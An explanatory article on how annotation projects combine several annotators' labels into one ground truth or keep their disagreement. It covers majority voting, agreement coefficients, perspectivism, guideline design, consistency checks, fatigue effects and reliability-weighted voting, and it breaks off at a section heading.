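# Combining annotators' labels into one ground truth, or modelling how annotators differ

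## Why datasets reduce several labels to one, and why annotators disagree

In supervised learning, a machine learning model learns from examples that people have already answered. For example, someone reads a comment and marks it toxic or harmless, or looks at a scan and names the disease. These people are called annotators (or raters, in some papers), and their answers are called labels. Because anyone can make a mistake, many projects ask several people about the same item. Most of these projects then reduce the labels to one before training, and the dataset records this ground truth label as correct. Any rule for combining the labels into one is a form of aggregation.

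Aggregating labels makes sense when all the annotators were trying to report the same fact. But many datasets now contain judgements about offence, emotion or writing quality, on which two careful people can differ without either having made a mistake. Researchers must then either decide what a combined label represents or keep the labels separate and use other methods to train and score their model.

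### The annotation table

A labelled dataset can be pictured as a table with a row for each item and a column for each annotator. Each cell holds one annotator's label for one item. Most cells are empty, since few projects can pay everyone to label everything. *Learning from Disagreement* (Uma, Fornaciari and colleagues, 2021) describes a dataset of more than 14,000 words from Twitter posts, in which 177 people marked parts of speech and each word received at least five labels. A row with five labels is about 3% full. Other tables are even emptier. According to *Truth Is a Lie* (Aroyo and Welty, 2015), more than 90% of the examples are often seen by only one annotator, and several annotators label the small remainder so that the project can measure agreement.

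In a small example, five annotators each judge the same four online comments. Annotators 1 to 3 call only comment 1 toxic, while annotators 4 and 5 call comments 1, 2 and 3 toxic.

| Comment | Ann. 1 | Ann. 2 | Ann. 3 | Ann. 4 | Ann. 5 | Majority label | Share who chose "toxic" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | toxic | toxic | toxic | toxic | toxic | toxic | 100% |
| 2 | not | not | not | toxic | toxic | not toxic | 40% |
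| 3 | not | not | not | toxic | toxic | not toxic | 40% |
| 4 | not | not | not | not | not | not toxic | 0% |

The majority label comes from a majority vote, which picks the answer that the most annotators chose. If the vote ties, a project can drop the item or ask one more person. Averaging suits numerical labels, such as ratings from 1 to 5. If "toxic" counts as 1 and "not toxic" as 0, the average is the share in the last column, which a project can round to a single answer or keep as a soft label. In expert adjudication, a skilled annotator, often a specialist in the subject, reviews the labels and decides each item's final label. This is slow and expensive, but unlike a vote, it can correct an error that most of the annotators made.

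*Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2024) reviews 591 papers that introduced text datasets. Among the papers where combining labels was applicable, 34% reported majority voting, 14% manual adjudication and 1% a latent-truth model, which estimates the hidden correct label together with each annotator's error rates. Another 46% did not report clearly, or at all, how they reached one label.

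### Why projects want one label

Datasets reduce several labels to one partly because of the standard tools. A classifier outputs a probability for each possible answer, and training usually adjusts it to lower its cross-entropy loss. For an item with one recorded label, that loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that label. A model that gives "toxic" a probability of 0.8 has a loss of 0.22 if the recorded label is "toxic" and 1.61 if it is "not toxic". The same formula can use the share of annotators who chose each label instead of a single answer, but Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008) found in *Get Another Label?* that existing software packages did not accept such shares, even for methods that could in principle have used them.

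The common scores also need a recorded answer. Accuracy is the proportion of items on which the model matches that answer. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so a model cannot do well on it by flagging everything. Precision is the share of flagged comments that the dataset records as toxic, and recall is the share of comments recorded as toxic that the model flagged. ROC AUC is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen toxic comment above a randomly chosen non-toxic one; random scoring gives 0.5.

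One label per item also takes little storage, since it needs only one column however many people annotated the item. *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* (Cabitza, Campagner and Basile, 2023) describes majority voting as the most frequent, fastest and cheapest way to remove disagreement.

The better argument is statistical. Suppose that each of five annotators is right 70% of the time and that their mistakes are independent. The majority is right when five, four or three of them are right:

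0.7⁵ + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² = 0.168 + 0.360 + 0.309 = 0.837

If five annotators are each right 70% of the time, their majority label is right 84% of the time. With three annotators the figure is 78%, and with eleven it is 92%. The gain depends on how accurate the individual annotators are. Sheng and colleagues show that when each is 90% accurate, going from three annotators to eleven brings little benefit. The same year, in *Cheap and Fast*, Snow and colleagues (2008) gave practical evidence for using cheap labels. On five language tasks, labels from paid non-experts on the crowd-work site Mechanical Turk agreed closely with existing expert labels.

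The mathematics is the jury theorem that Condorcet published in 1785. Its first premise is that one of the answers is correct independently of how anyone votes (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Jury Theorems*, 2021). Comment 2 may not meet that condition. If annotators 4 and 5 hold a stricter idea of toxicity, then the three-to-two vote shows which idea was more common among these five people. Hiring more annotators from the same pool would give a more precise estimate of how common each idea is, but it would not establish whether the comment is toxic.

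The calculation also holds only if annotators make their mistakes independently, and keeping them apart does not guarantee this. Annotators who never confer still share a language, a set of instructions and anything misleading in the item itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that such common causes usually push errors in the same direction. In the extreme case where five annotators' errors always coincide, their majority label is right 70% of the time, the same as one annotator's.

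Majority voting also depends on annotators' skill. If each annotator is right only 40% of the time, the majority of five is right 32% of the time, and adding more such annotators makes it worse. Someone who is right on most items can easily fall below half on the confusing ones, where help is most needed. Unequal skill causes a milder problem. If three annotators are right 90%, 70% and 50% of the time, their majority is right 80% of the time, which is worse than using the best annotator alone.

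### Where disagreement comes from

In *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of more than 110 works, Xu and Jurgens (2026) trace disagreement to the item, the task design and the annotator.

Annotators can disagree because an item supports more than one reading or lacks the context that would settle its meaning. Uma and colleagues give the example of a dialogue about railway freight in which one speaker asks the other to hook up an engine to a boxcar and "send it to Corning". Annotators can defend either the engine or the boxcar as the meaning of "it". The boxcar becomes the likelier answer only several turns later, when the speakers discuss filling it with oranges.

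Task design covers the categories, the wording of the guidelines, the interface and the working conditions. In LabelMe, a collection of photographs, the categories "inside city", "street" and "tall building" overlap, so one picture can fit several of them. Uma and colleagues show a photograph officially labelled "street" that every annotator labelled "inside city", though none of them misperceived the scene. Rating scales with many steps produce more variation than yes-or-no questions, and fatigue shifts people's answers over a long session.

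Annotators disagree partly because they make mistakes. They lose concentration or rush through tasks to earn more per hour, and Xu and Jurgens cite a study of four language tasks in which people gave inconsistent responses about 25% of the time. Annotators also differ in their knowledge and values, which are stable from day to day. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Kapania and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which students and members of the community concerned labelled tweets from vulnerable populations in Chicago. The community members flagged more posts as aggressive, which the researchers attributed to protectiveness towards their own neighbourhoods. But on less socially charged tasks, such as judging whether two words have similar meanings, demographic traits do not consistently explain who disagrees.

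Disagreement in a dataset can come from several of these sources at once, in proportions that vary a great deal. In Phrase Detectives, a corpus in which annotators mark what the noun phrases in a text refer to, 64.3% of the items contain some disagreement. Uma and colleagues report that only 12.6% of those cases come from ambiguity in the text, so not every split vote in that corpus reflects a legitimate difference in reading. But even part-of-speech tagging, which seems purely factual, has cases that are hard to settle. Experts and non-experts alike split over whether "out" in "get out" is a particle or a preposition, and more detailed guidelines did not end the dispute.

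### What an agreement coefficient measures

Projects usually summarise disagreement in one number. The simplest is the percentage of items on which two annotators agree, but two people who both answer "not toxic" nearly all the time will agree often by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each annotator uses each label. Annotators 1 and 4 in the example agree on two comments out of four, so Pₒ is 0.5. Annotator 1 labels a quarter of the comments "toxic" and annotator 4 labels three quarters "toxic", so Pₑ is 0.375 and kappa is 0.2. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

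Kappa compares two people who have both labelled every item. Fleiss' kappa handles larger groups but needs the same number of labels for each item. James (2026) points out in *Counting on Consensus* that Krippendorff's alpha allows missing labels, which makes it the natural choice for a sparse table. Alpha is 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. In the example, 12 of the 40 pairs of labels on the same comment differ (Dₒ = 0.30), and 99 of the 190 possible pairs among all 20 labels differ (Dₑ = 0.52), so alpha is 0.42. By a common convention, anything under 0.667 is unreliable and 0.8 or more is sound, though Klie and colleagues note that such cut-offs are arbitrary and have no theoretical foundation.

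These figures do not show why people disagreed. Kappa between annotators 1 and 4 would be 0.2 whether annotator 4 held a stricter standard, had misunderstood the guidelines or had clicked carelessly on two comments. Alpha does not depend on who dissented. If annotators 1 and 2, rather than 4 and 5, had called comment 3 toxic, the counts for each comment would be the same and alpha would still be 0.42. In the original table the same two people dissent both times, which looks like a consistent standard, whereas in the altered one the dissenters change, as they would if people were making slips. Kappa for each pair of annotators would differ between the two tables, but it cannot show whether annotators 4 and 5 share a view or a misreading.

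Random and systematic disagreement affect training differently. Reidsma and Carletta (2008), in *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, simulated both with 3,000 artificial items whose true labels they knew. They corrupted the labels to varying degrees, trained a neural network on 2,000 items and tested it on the rest, once against the corrupted labels and once against the true ones. Random errors had little effect on what the network learned, and its accuracy was higher against the true labels than against the corrupted ones. When the simulated annotator overused one label, the network learned to overuse it too, and because the test labels contained the same bias, its measured accuracy could be too high. Where the true pattern in the data was weak, this could happen even with kappa above 0.8. Krippendorff (2008), in *Systematic and Random Disagreement and the Reliability of Nominal Data*,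 likewise objected that most reliability measures do not separate the two kinds of disagreement, and proposed measures that do.

High agreement calls for the same caution, because annotators can agree perfectly and share a misconception, as *Modernizing Ground Truth* (2026) notes of data in education research. Crowd workers can also agree because they suppress their own judgement. Munir and colleagues describe workers doing this because platforms refuse to pay for answers that depart from the instructions.

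### How the view of disagreement changed

Researchers long took disagreement as a sign that the task was badly defined or the annotators badly trained. Aroyo and Welty challenged that assumption in 2015. They asked crowd workers which relation a sentence from a medical text expresses between two terms, such as whether a drug treats a disease or causes it. The workers were unanimous about a sentence that plainly called antibiotics the first treatment for typhus, but they split on one that mentioned a shortage of antibiotics and the use of DDT against the insects that carry typhus. Aroyo and Welty concluded that disagreement is a signal because it shows which sentences are unclear, and they listed "one truth" first among seven myths of annotation. They also claimed that truth is entirely relative outside mathematics. Their data do not require so strong a claim, and the workers' unanimity on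 the first sentence counts somewhat against it.

In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) proposes the term "human label variation" for plausible differences between annotators, whether they come from ambiguity, uncertainty, real disagreement or there being several correct answers. The term excludes errors, such as slips of attention. Plank prefers "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" implies that the views cannot all be valid. She accepts a single ground truth where people largely agree, such as on whether a picture contains a bird, but rejects it for questions such as whether a comment is toxic.

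Cabitza and colleagues turned this into a programme, perspectivism, which holds that annotators' differing labels belong in training and evaluation. They had found that majority labels can represent very few annotators. In one study of emotion recognition, annotators on average agreed with the majority less than half the time. Their weak perspectivism asks a project to collect many labels for each item but still allows it to reduce them to one, so an ordinary majority vote over a large crowd would satisfy it. Strong perspectivism keeps all the labels when the project trains or tests its models. In *Perspectivist approaches to natural language processing*, Frenda, Abercrombie and colleagues (2024) define the weak version slightly differently, as an approach that stops at collecting and analysing the separate labels.

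How far practice has followed depends on the area surveyed. In their survey of modelling methods, Xu and Jurgens see a move towards predicting the full distribution of annotators' answers. Munir and colleagues reviewed 346 papers from 2020 to 2025 on how people produce and combine labels, and argue that the field still widely treats disagreement as noise to remove.

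## Collecting labels so that mistakes can be told from differences of view

An agreement coefficient does not show why annotators disagreed, and analysts cannot work out why later if the project never collected the information they need. The most important choices come early, starting with what the project asks annotators to do.

### Asking for a standard or for an opinion

Annotators need to know whether to give their own opinion or apply a rule. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) calls guidelines prescriptive if they set one standard for everyone to apply, and descriptive if they invite each annotator's own view. A social media company training a model to enforce its content policy needs prescriptive labels, because the model should follow the policy whatever the annotators think of it. A researcher studying how people's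 ideas of hate speech differ needs descriptive ones.

A split vote means different things under prescriptive and descriptive guidelines. In the earlier example, three annotators called comment 2 harmless and two called it toxic. Under prescriptive guidelines, either someone misapplied the rule or the rule does not cover the comment, so the project should correct the labels or rewrite the rule. Under descriptive guidelines, the split may be what the project wanted to learn. But if the instructions say only "mark the toxic comments", some annotators will guess what the project wants while others give their own opinion, and nobody can tell afterwards who did which. Röttger and colleagues argue that most language datasets have this problem, with labels that neither apply one standard consistently nor record opinions in a form that anyone can interpret.

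To show how much the instructions matter, one study randomly assigned 60 annotators to three groups of 20. Each group labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not hateful.

| Group | Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | Asked whether the annotator personally felt the post was hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive | Asked whether the post met the criteria for hate speech, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
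| Control | Same question as the prescriptive group, with only a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Kappa is low in the descriptive and control groups because chance agreement was high: the published figures imply about 67% in the descriptive group.

The control group matters most to anyone writing instructions. Its members read an impersonal question and a definition, but they agreed with each other no more than the people who reported their feelings did, and the two groups did not differ systematically in which posts divided their members. A short definition apparently left people using their own standards, and people applied a shared one only when given detailed guidelines.

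High agreement in the prescriptive group does not make its standard a good one. Whoever writes the guidelines chooses whose idea of hate speech the dataset will contain, although readers can inspect a written standard and object to it. Annotators also use their own judgement where the guidelines leave gaps, so even a prescriptive dataset contains some legitimate differences of view. The weakness of descriptive guidelines is that a label clicked by accident looks the same as one that reflects an annotator's opinion.

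Small changes in a question can shift the answers too. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which people judged the same material either as a matter of fact (for example, whether an outfit matched a description) or as a possible breach of a rule (whether it broke a dress code based on that description). People reported the relevant features more readily than a violation, perhaps because a violation has consequences for someone. A project that collects factual labels and then uses them to enforce a rule may therefore find more violations than its annotators would have. Annotators often want to know the purpose of a task. In a survey of Mechanical Turk workers that the paper cites, more than two-thirds thought knowing it would help them with confusing tasks.

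Some projects now show annotators a label suggested by a model and ask them to confirm or correct it. Munir and colleagues report that workers are more likely to accept a plausible suggestion than to do the extra work of disagreeing. Agreement between annotators then partly reflects the suggestion they all saw, so a project studying differences of view should collect at least some labels without showing a suggestion.

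### Many items or many annotators

Suppose a project can buy 10,000 labels and wants to estimate, for each comment, the share of people who would call it toxic. If the true share is p and K randomly chosen people label the comment, the estimate will typically be off by about √(p(1 − p)/K), its standard error. The table applies the formula to a comment that 40% of people would call toxic.

| Items | Annotators per item | Standard error of the share | Chance that the majority label is "toxic" |
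|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.49 | 40% |
| 2,000 | 5 | 0.22 | 32% |
| 100 | 100 | 0.05 | 2% |

A single annotator can only give an estimate of 0% or 100%. Five annotators give a better estimate, but for nearly a third of such comments their majority label will be the opposite of what most people think. A hundred annotators measure the share well, but the project can then afford to label only 100 comments.

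The ranking reverses if the goal is to estimate the average share over all comments of some kind. Suppose this average is 40% and the share varies from comment to comment with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. If different people label each comment, the standard error of the average is 0.5 percentage points with 10,000 comments, 0.8 with 2,000 and 3.0 with 100. The error is largest with 100 comments because they may not be typical of the rest, however accurately each one's share is measured.

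With a fixed number of labels, researchers can either label more items or collect more labels for each item. Google Research's *Building better AI benchmarks* notes that most use one to five raters per item. Recent simulations suggest that this is often too few for comparing models. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, examined seven datasets and found that, for the same total number of labels, collecting as many as 100 per item could give more reproducible comparisons than collecting fewer per item. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, extended the work to five datasets with categorical labels and found that a total of 1,000 labels or fewer could be enough, provided that each item had more than ten.

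Both studies assumed that the labels on one item are independent of those on the next, but the same person usually labels many items, and a strict annotator is likely to be strict on all of them. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, dropped this assumption. They resampled real labels to create a pool of human answers and two artificial models. Model A's answers came from the same source as the human ones, so it imitated people as well as any model could. Model B was the same except that the researchers changed a set fraction of its answers at random. They looked for the smallest number of labels needed for a statistical test to rank A above B.

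One of their sources was DICES (Diversity in Conversational AI Evaluation for Safety), a dataset that Lora Aroyo and colleagues released in 2023. In the version they used, 123 raters each judged the safety of all 350 conversations. With 30% of B's answers changed, a test based on accuracy against the most common label needed 5,000 labels and worked best with 40 raters per conversation. A test of how closely each model matched the share of raters who gave each answer needed 1,000 labels, with 100 raters on each of ten conversations. With 20% changed, the accuracy test failed even with 50,000 labels, while the test based on shares needed 2,500.

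Ignoring which rater gave each label made the results look more certain than they were. In the accuracy test with 5,000 labels, the p-value (the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the models were equally good) was 0.045 when the simulation tracked raters and 0.019 when it did not.

More raters per item did not always help. On a dataset of 107,620 social media comments, accuracy was highest with a single rater per comment. But few people had rated each of those comments, and DICES gave similar results when Pandita and colleagues cut it down to five raters. The result may therefore be due more to how few raters the source data had per comment than to anything specific to toxicity.

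These simulations concern testing rather than training, and they compare a perfect imitator with a copy that makes random mistakes, whereas real models tend to err on particular kinds of item. Ten conversations also cannot cover everything users might say to a chatbot. A project can use different ratios of annotators to comments for training and testing. With 10,000 labels, it could collect one label for each of 5,000 training comments and have 50 annotators label each of 100 test comments. This would reduce the standard error in the example to 0.07 for the test comments, where the project needs to measure disagreement.

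### Who annotates, and what to record about them

Comparing annotators is easiest when they have labelled the same items. In DICES, every rater labelled every conversation, filling all 43,050 rater-conversation pairs, so if younger and older raters differ in how often they call a conversation unsafe, the difference cannot come from the conversations. In the social media dataset, a few annotators labelled all the comments in each batch of 20. If one batch has many "toxic" labels, its comments may be worse or its annotators stricter. In simulations by Pandita and colleagues, accounting for these batches raised the number of labels needed for the accuracy test from 500 to 2,500. A project that cannot have every annotator label every item can still give them all a shared set of items and divide up the rest.

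Dividing even 123 raters into groups leaves few in each. If 40% of a group would call an item unsafe, an estimate of that share has a standard error of 0.09 with 30 raters from the group and 0.15 with ten. A dataset with a diverse pool of raters can therefore still provide little information about people who belong to two or three small groups at once.

Which background questions are worth asking depends on the task. Röttger and colleagues cite findings that young adults and people who identify as LGBTQ+ are more likely to call random social media comments toxic, and that annotators who are not Black are more likely to call African American English toxic. In work on hate speech that Fleisig and colleagues describe, race helped predict people's labels, but gender and education did not. People's use of social media and their opinion on whether toxic content is a problem helped a great deal.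 One question about attitudes may therefore be more useful than several about demographics. Language can also matter, as some apparent errors by Venezuelan image labellers arose because Spanish words covered slightly different sets of objects from their English translations.

At a minimum, a project should give each annotator an anonymous ID and keep it with every label, as Prabhakaran and colleagues urged dataset creators to do in 2021. Without IDs, nobody can tell whether the same people dissent each time. IDs also show who did most of the labelling. Crowdsourcing projects often set no limit on how many items one person may label, and Fleisig and colleagues warn that the dataset may then reflect mainly the opinions of its most prolific annotators.

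Recording more about annotators makes them easier to identify. An anonymous ID hides an annotator's name but links hundreds of their judgements, perhaps on race, religion or politics. In one small study discussed below, a single annotator described themselves as Asian. If such a dataset listed ethnicity beside each ID, anyone who knew that this person had taken part could look up all their answers. Sorting ages into broad bands and releasing sensitive details only to approved researchers would reduce the risk but limit what others could study.

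The risk is greatest for small minorities, who are often the people whose views perspectivist researchers most want to record. Fleisig and colleagues add that repeated requests for labels can burden these groups without improving the services they receive. They suggest methods that learn from fewer labels, privacy-preserving machine learning, and arrangements that let a community keep ownership of its data.

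### Quality checks that leave room for dissent

Many projects remove annotators who often disagree with the majority. This removes careless annotators, but also anyone with a consistent minority view. In the example table, this would exclude annotators 4 and 5, who match the majority label on only half of the comments.

Alternatively, Fleisig and colleagues recommend including control items so clear that the project is willing to assume no reasonable person would disagree about them. Comments 1 and 4 could serve as controls, and annotators 4 and 5 would pass both. Projects can also look for implausibly short completion times or check whether an annotator's answers to related questions are consistent. These checks catch inattention but not a misunderstanding that affects only the harder items.

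For those, it helps to set out what can influence a label. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, adapt a model from psychological testing and survey research:

Yᵢⱼₜ ~ f(μⱼ + δᵢⱼ, βⱼ, ρᵢ, σᵢⱼₜ)

Yᵢⱼₜ is the label that annotator i gives item j on occasion t. It depends on the meaning that people share (μⱼ), the annotator's own reading of the item (δᵢⱼ), the item's difficulty (βⱼ), the annotator's general habits (ρᵢ) and passing influences such as distraction (σᵢⱼₜ). Perspectivists mainly want to preserve δᵢⱼ. A project needs several annotators per item to estimate difficulty and several items per annotator to estimate habits. To separate an annotator's own reading from passing influences, it has to ask the same annotator about the same item more than once.

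Few projects check whether annotators give the same item the same label twice. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, searched more than 80,000 papers on language processing and found 56 that reported this intra-annotator consistency. Most of the papers that described their timing repeated the items within a single session, when annotators may remember their first answer. Two earlier studies found that consistency falls as the interval between the two labels grows.

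The researchers therefore waited two weeks between rounds. They chose 50 items from each of four datasets, and 16 crowd workers completed both rounds of all four tasks. This study produced the figure of about 25% inconsistent answers mentioned earlier. Entailment here means judging whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and anaphora means judging whether a phrase refers to something.

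| Task | Agreement between two annotators | Agreement of an annotator with their own earlier label | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | 68.3% | 74.4% | 6.1 |
| Sentiment | 63.6% | 69.2% | 5.6 |
| Entailment | 58.6% | 72.6% | 14.0 |
| Anaphora | 76.2% | 80.5% | 4.3 |
| Overall | 66.7% | 74.2% | 7.5 |

The last column gives a rough estimate of how much disagreement comes from lasting differences between people. Two annotators disagreed with each other 33.3% of the time, but annotators disagreed with their own earlier answers 25.8% of the time. If the two rounds are independent samples of a person's tendencies, even two people with identical tendencies would disagree about 25.8% of the time, so lasting differences would account for only the remaining 7.5 points. The difference is largest for entailment, which researchers often treat as objective, and smaller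 for offensive language.

These rates probably overstate inconsistency in ordinary data, because the researchers chose items on which earlier annotators had disagreed. But every annotator's consistency fell between 67.5% and 81.5%, so the problem was not confined to a few careless workers. A changed answer is also not always a mistake, since someone who finds two readings equally good may choose one this week and the other two weeks later.

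Abercrombie and colleagues hoped to identify the cause of a disagreement by comparing annotators' agreement with one another and their consistency with themselves. If annotators disagree but each is consistent, they probably hold different views. If they are also inconsistent with themselves, the item is probably ambiguous or difficult, or the work is poor. To test this, two researchers classified items as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. Their classifications did not match the pattern of agreement, and they barely agreed with each other, with kappas from 0.02 to 0.47 before discussion. The test may have failed because the theory is wrong or because the researchers' classifications were too unreliable to test it. Repeated items measure stability well, but they have not yet been shown to sort individual items by cause. Repeating items can also check the stability of people's choices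 between two chatbot answers.

Repeating items also doesn't reveal mistakes that an annotator makes consistently. A person who has misread the guidelines will probably misread them again two weeks later and give the same label. To find such mistakes, researchers have to know why the person chose the label.

### Written reasons and a second look

In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) asked annotators to explain their labels and later to judge those explanations. Four annotators labelled 500 entailment items from a collection in which earlier annotators had disagreed. They could give an item more than one label and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each, producing 1,933 label-explanation pairs.

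At least a month later, the same four people read all the pairs for each item, including their own, without names attached. They judged whether each explanation made sense for its label. The researchers counted a label as an error only if nobody who had given it still accepted their own explanation, so one person's continued acceptance was enough to keep a minority label.

The first round produced 878 distinct labels across the 500 items. The researchers marked 129 of these, or about 15%, as errors and kept the other 749. The error rate was 25% for "contradiction", 20% for "entailment" and 6% for "neutral". Items still had 1.5 labels on average after the annotators had withdrawn the labels they no longer defended, so much of the variation remained.

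In one clear case, four annotators read that Jesuits in Asia made little effort to convert local people, then judged the statement that the Jesuits' presence had helped to convert them. Three chose only "contradiction". The fourth chose both "contradiction" and "entailment", and explained "entailment" with a remark about a speaker who does not understand. Neither sentence mentions such a speaker, and all four annotators later rejected the explanation, including the one who wrote it.

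In a less simple item, the text said that a newspaper's price for preprints "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents per piece", and the statement was that preprints can cost as much as $5. One annotator chose "contradiction" because the text mentioned cents rather than dollars. On second reading, this annotator rejected the explanation, but two of the other three accepted it. Whether the label counts as an error therefore depends on whether its author or the author's peers decide. Over the whole dataset, peer judgement was stricter, removing 27% of the labels compared with 15% for self-judgement.

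Deleting labels that their own annotators rejected raised Krippendorff's alpha from 0.35 to 0.50, and deleting those that peers rejected raised it to 0.69. Much of the second rise is built into the method, since deleting labels that most other people reject leaves labels on which people agree. It does not show that the deleted labels were mistakes. Self-judgement also has a weakness, because annotators saw other people's explanations before judging their own. Some may have recognised a slip, while others may have found another argument more persuasive.

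The 15% figure also depends on these four people. Chew and colleagues analysed the data and found that the chance of an annotator rejecting their own label varied a great deal between annotators but hardly at all between items. An annotator one standard deviation above the average had about 3.3 times the average odds of doing so. Four annotators who were more self-critical might have produced a much higher error rate on the same 500 items.

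Other evidence suggests that carelessness does not explain all the variation in the dataset. Chew and colleagues found that the odds of people withdrawing a label were about a third lower on ambiguous items, even though those labels departed from the consensus far more often. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) reports that kappa between pairs of the four annotators ranges from 0.31 to 0.41, so no one annotator stands apart. Their habits also differ, with one using "neutral" most often and another using "contradiction" most often.

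Chew and colleagues concluded that the dataset fits a model of individual truths better than one shared truth, but their evidence is mixed. They modelled whether each judge would accept each label, and estimated a variance of 1.16 between judges, 0.94 between items and 0.23 between pairings of labeller and judge. The variance between judges may mean only that some are more lenient than others. The variance between pairings is the best sign that certain people share a way of reading, but it is much smaller than the variance between items. Part of it may also come from annotators favouring their own labels, because the 16 pairings include each annotator judging their own work. The researchers also caution that two annotators can agree consistently because they share a shortcut or the same training.

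The method is labour-intensive. Each annotator spent about 26 hours on the first round and 15 on the second, or roughly 20 minutes of combined work per item. In 2024, GPT-4 found errors better than specialised detection methods did but not as well as people, so software could not yet replace the second round. A large project could apply the full procedure to a random sample, use it to estimate the error rate and revise the guidelines, and collect ordinary labels for the rest. VariErr NLI later became one of the test datasets in the LeWiDi-2025 competition on learning from disagreement.

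### Fatigue and working conditions

Some critics object that researchers may mistake the effects of bad working conditions for differences of view. Valette (2024), in *What Does Perspectivism Mean?*, describes annotation as repetitive, poorly paid production-line work and argues that such conditions can cause variation. In Valette's view, perspectivists record an annotator's sincere answer at a given moment without asking whether the person was tired, worried or hungry. Valette proposes fewer, broader judgements that allow time for thought, such as assessing an author's posts together instead of labelling each one in seconds. The paper presents no data of its own, but Xu and Jurgens cite experiments showing that item order, fatigue and satisficing (settling for the first acceptable answer) all shift people's responses.

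Averaging removes such effects only if they shift labels in different directions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, calculate the shift for comparisons of chatbot answers, and the same arithmetic applies to other labels. If a fraction f of labels comes from people in an altered state, such as distress after reading violent material, and that state changes the probability of an answer by δ, the overall share of that answer changes by f × δ. With f = 0.20 and δ = 0.15, a share of 50% becomes 53%, however many people the project hires.

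Shared conditions also reduce how much information extra annotators add. If N annotators work in groups of n, and answers within a group have correlation ρ, they are equivalent to N / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent annotators. For example, 1,000 people in groups of 200 with a correlation of 0.1 are equivalent to about 48 independent annotators.

These numbers are illustrative. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, but have no direct evidence that psychological strain affects preference data. Most of the public evidence of such strain comes from content moderation, where workers see disturbing material all day. The size of the effect in ordinary annotation is unknown.

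Ordinary checks can miss the effects of fatigue. Agreement between annotators may even rise if they are all tired in the same way. Repeating an item two weeks later will not help if the annotator sees it at the end of a long shift both times. The second round of VariErr would catch a slip that an annotator recognises once rested, but not a reaction that persists for months.

A project can detect some of these effects if it records when each label arrived and shows items to each annotator in a different random order. If everyone sees the same order, they all label the last items when tired, and fatigue looks like item difficulty. With random orders, an analyst can test whether annotators choose "toxic" more often as a session goes on, regardless of which comments they see. Showing some items both early and late in a session tests for the same change within one annotator, and control items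 near the end show whether attention has dropped.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest looking for the effects of shared conditions in annotators whose labels change at the same time, particularly after a change in workload or in the amount of distressing material. They would count stable labels over time as evidence against their hypothesis, after controlling for topic, model version and changes to the instructions. The timing of a change does not identify its cause, since new guidelines and a new work schedule may be introduced in the same week.

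These records cannot reveal an effect that is always present. If every annotator always works long hours on distressing material, the data contain no better conditions for comparison. The project would have to create the comparison by randomly assigning some annotators to shorter sessions or less distressing material and giving both groups the same items. This design, which Röttger and colleagues used to test instructions, would show directly how far an apparent difference of view depends on working conditions.

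## Combining labels when there is one right answer

Some annotation questions, such as which of two events in a news story happened first, have a correct answer regardless of what annotators think. The aim in combining labels for these questions is to get the correct answer as often as possible. Majority voting falls short because it counts careful and careless annotators equally. Giving more weight to reliable annotators works better, but it requires knowing who they are.

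### Weighing votes by reliability

If researchers know how often each annotator gives each answer when a particular answer is true, they can use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each possible true label for an item. Passonneau and Carpenter's *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (2014) works through an example in which three annotators label one item, and 20% of all items belong to category 1 and 80% to category 2.

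| Annotator | Label given | Chance of giving it if the truth is 1 | Chance of giving it if the truth is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| B | 1 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| C | 2 | 0.10 | 0.80 |

For category 1, the share of items and the three chances multiply to 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10 = 0.00975. For category 2, they multiply to 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.0768. The probability of category 1 is therefore 0.00975 / (0.00975 + 0.0768), or 11%, although two of the three annotators chose it. C's label is eight times as likely when the truth is 2 as when it is 1, and this outweighs the labels of A and B together.

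The calculation is simpler when there are two equally common answers and each annotator is equally accurate on both. Each vote then has a weight of log(a / (1 − a)), where a is the annotator's accuracy. The weight is 2.20 for someone who is right 90% of the time, 0.41 at 60% and zero at 50%. One annotator with 90% accuracy therefore outweighs five with 60% accuracy who all chose the other answer.

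A project can measure these accuracies by giving annotators some items that experts have already labelled. In *Cheap and Fast*, Snow and colleagues did this with crowd workers. Their weighted votes were more accurate than majority voting by 4.0 percentage points on an entailment task and 3.4 points on ordering events in time, averaged over pools of two to ten workers. But many projects have few expert labels or none.

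### Estimating labels and error rates together

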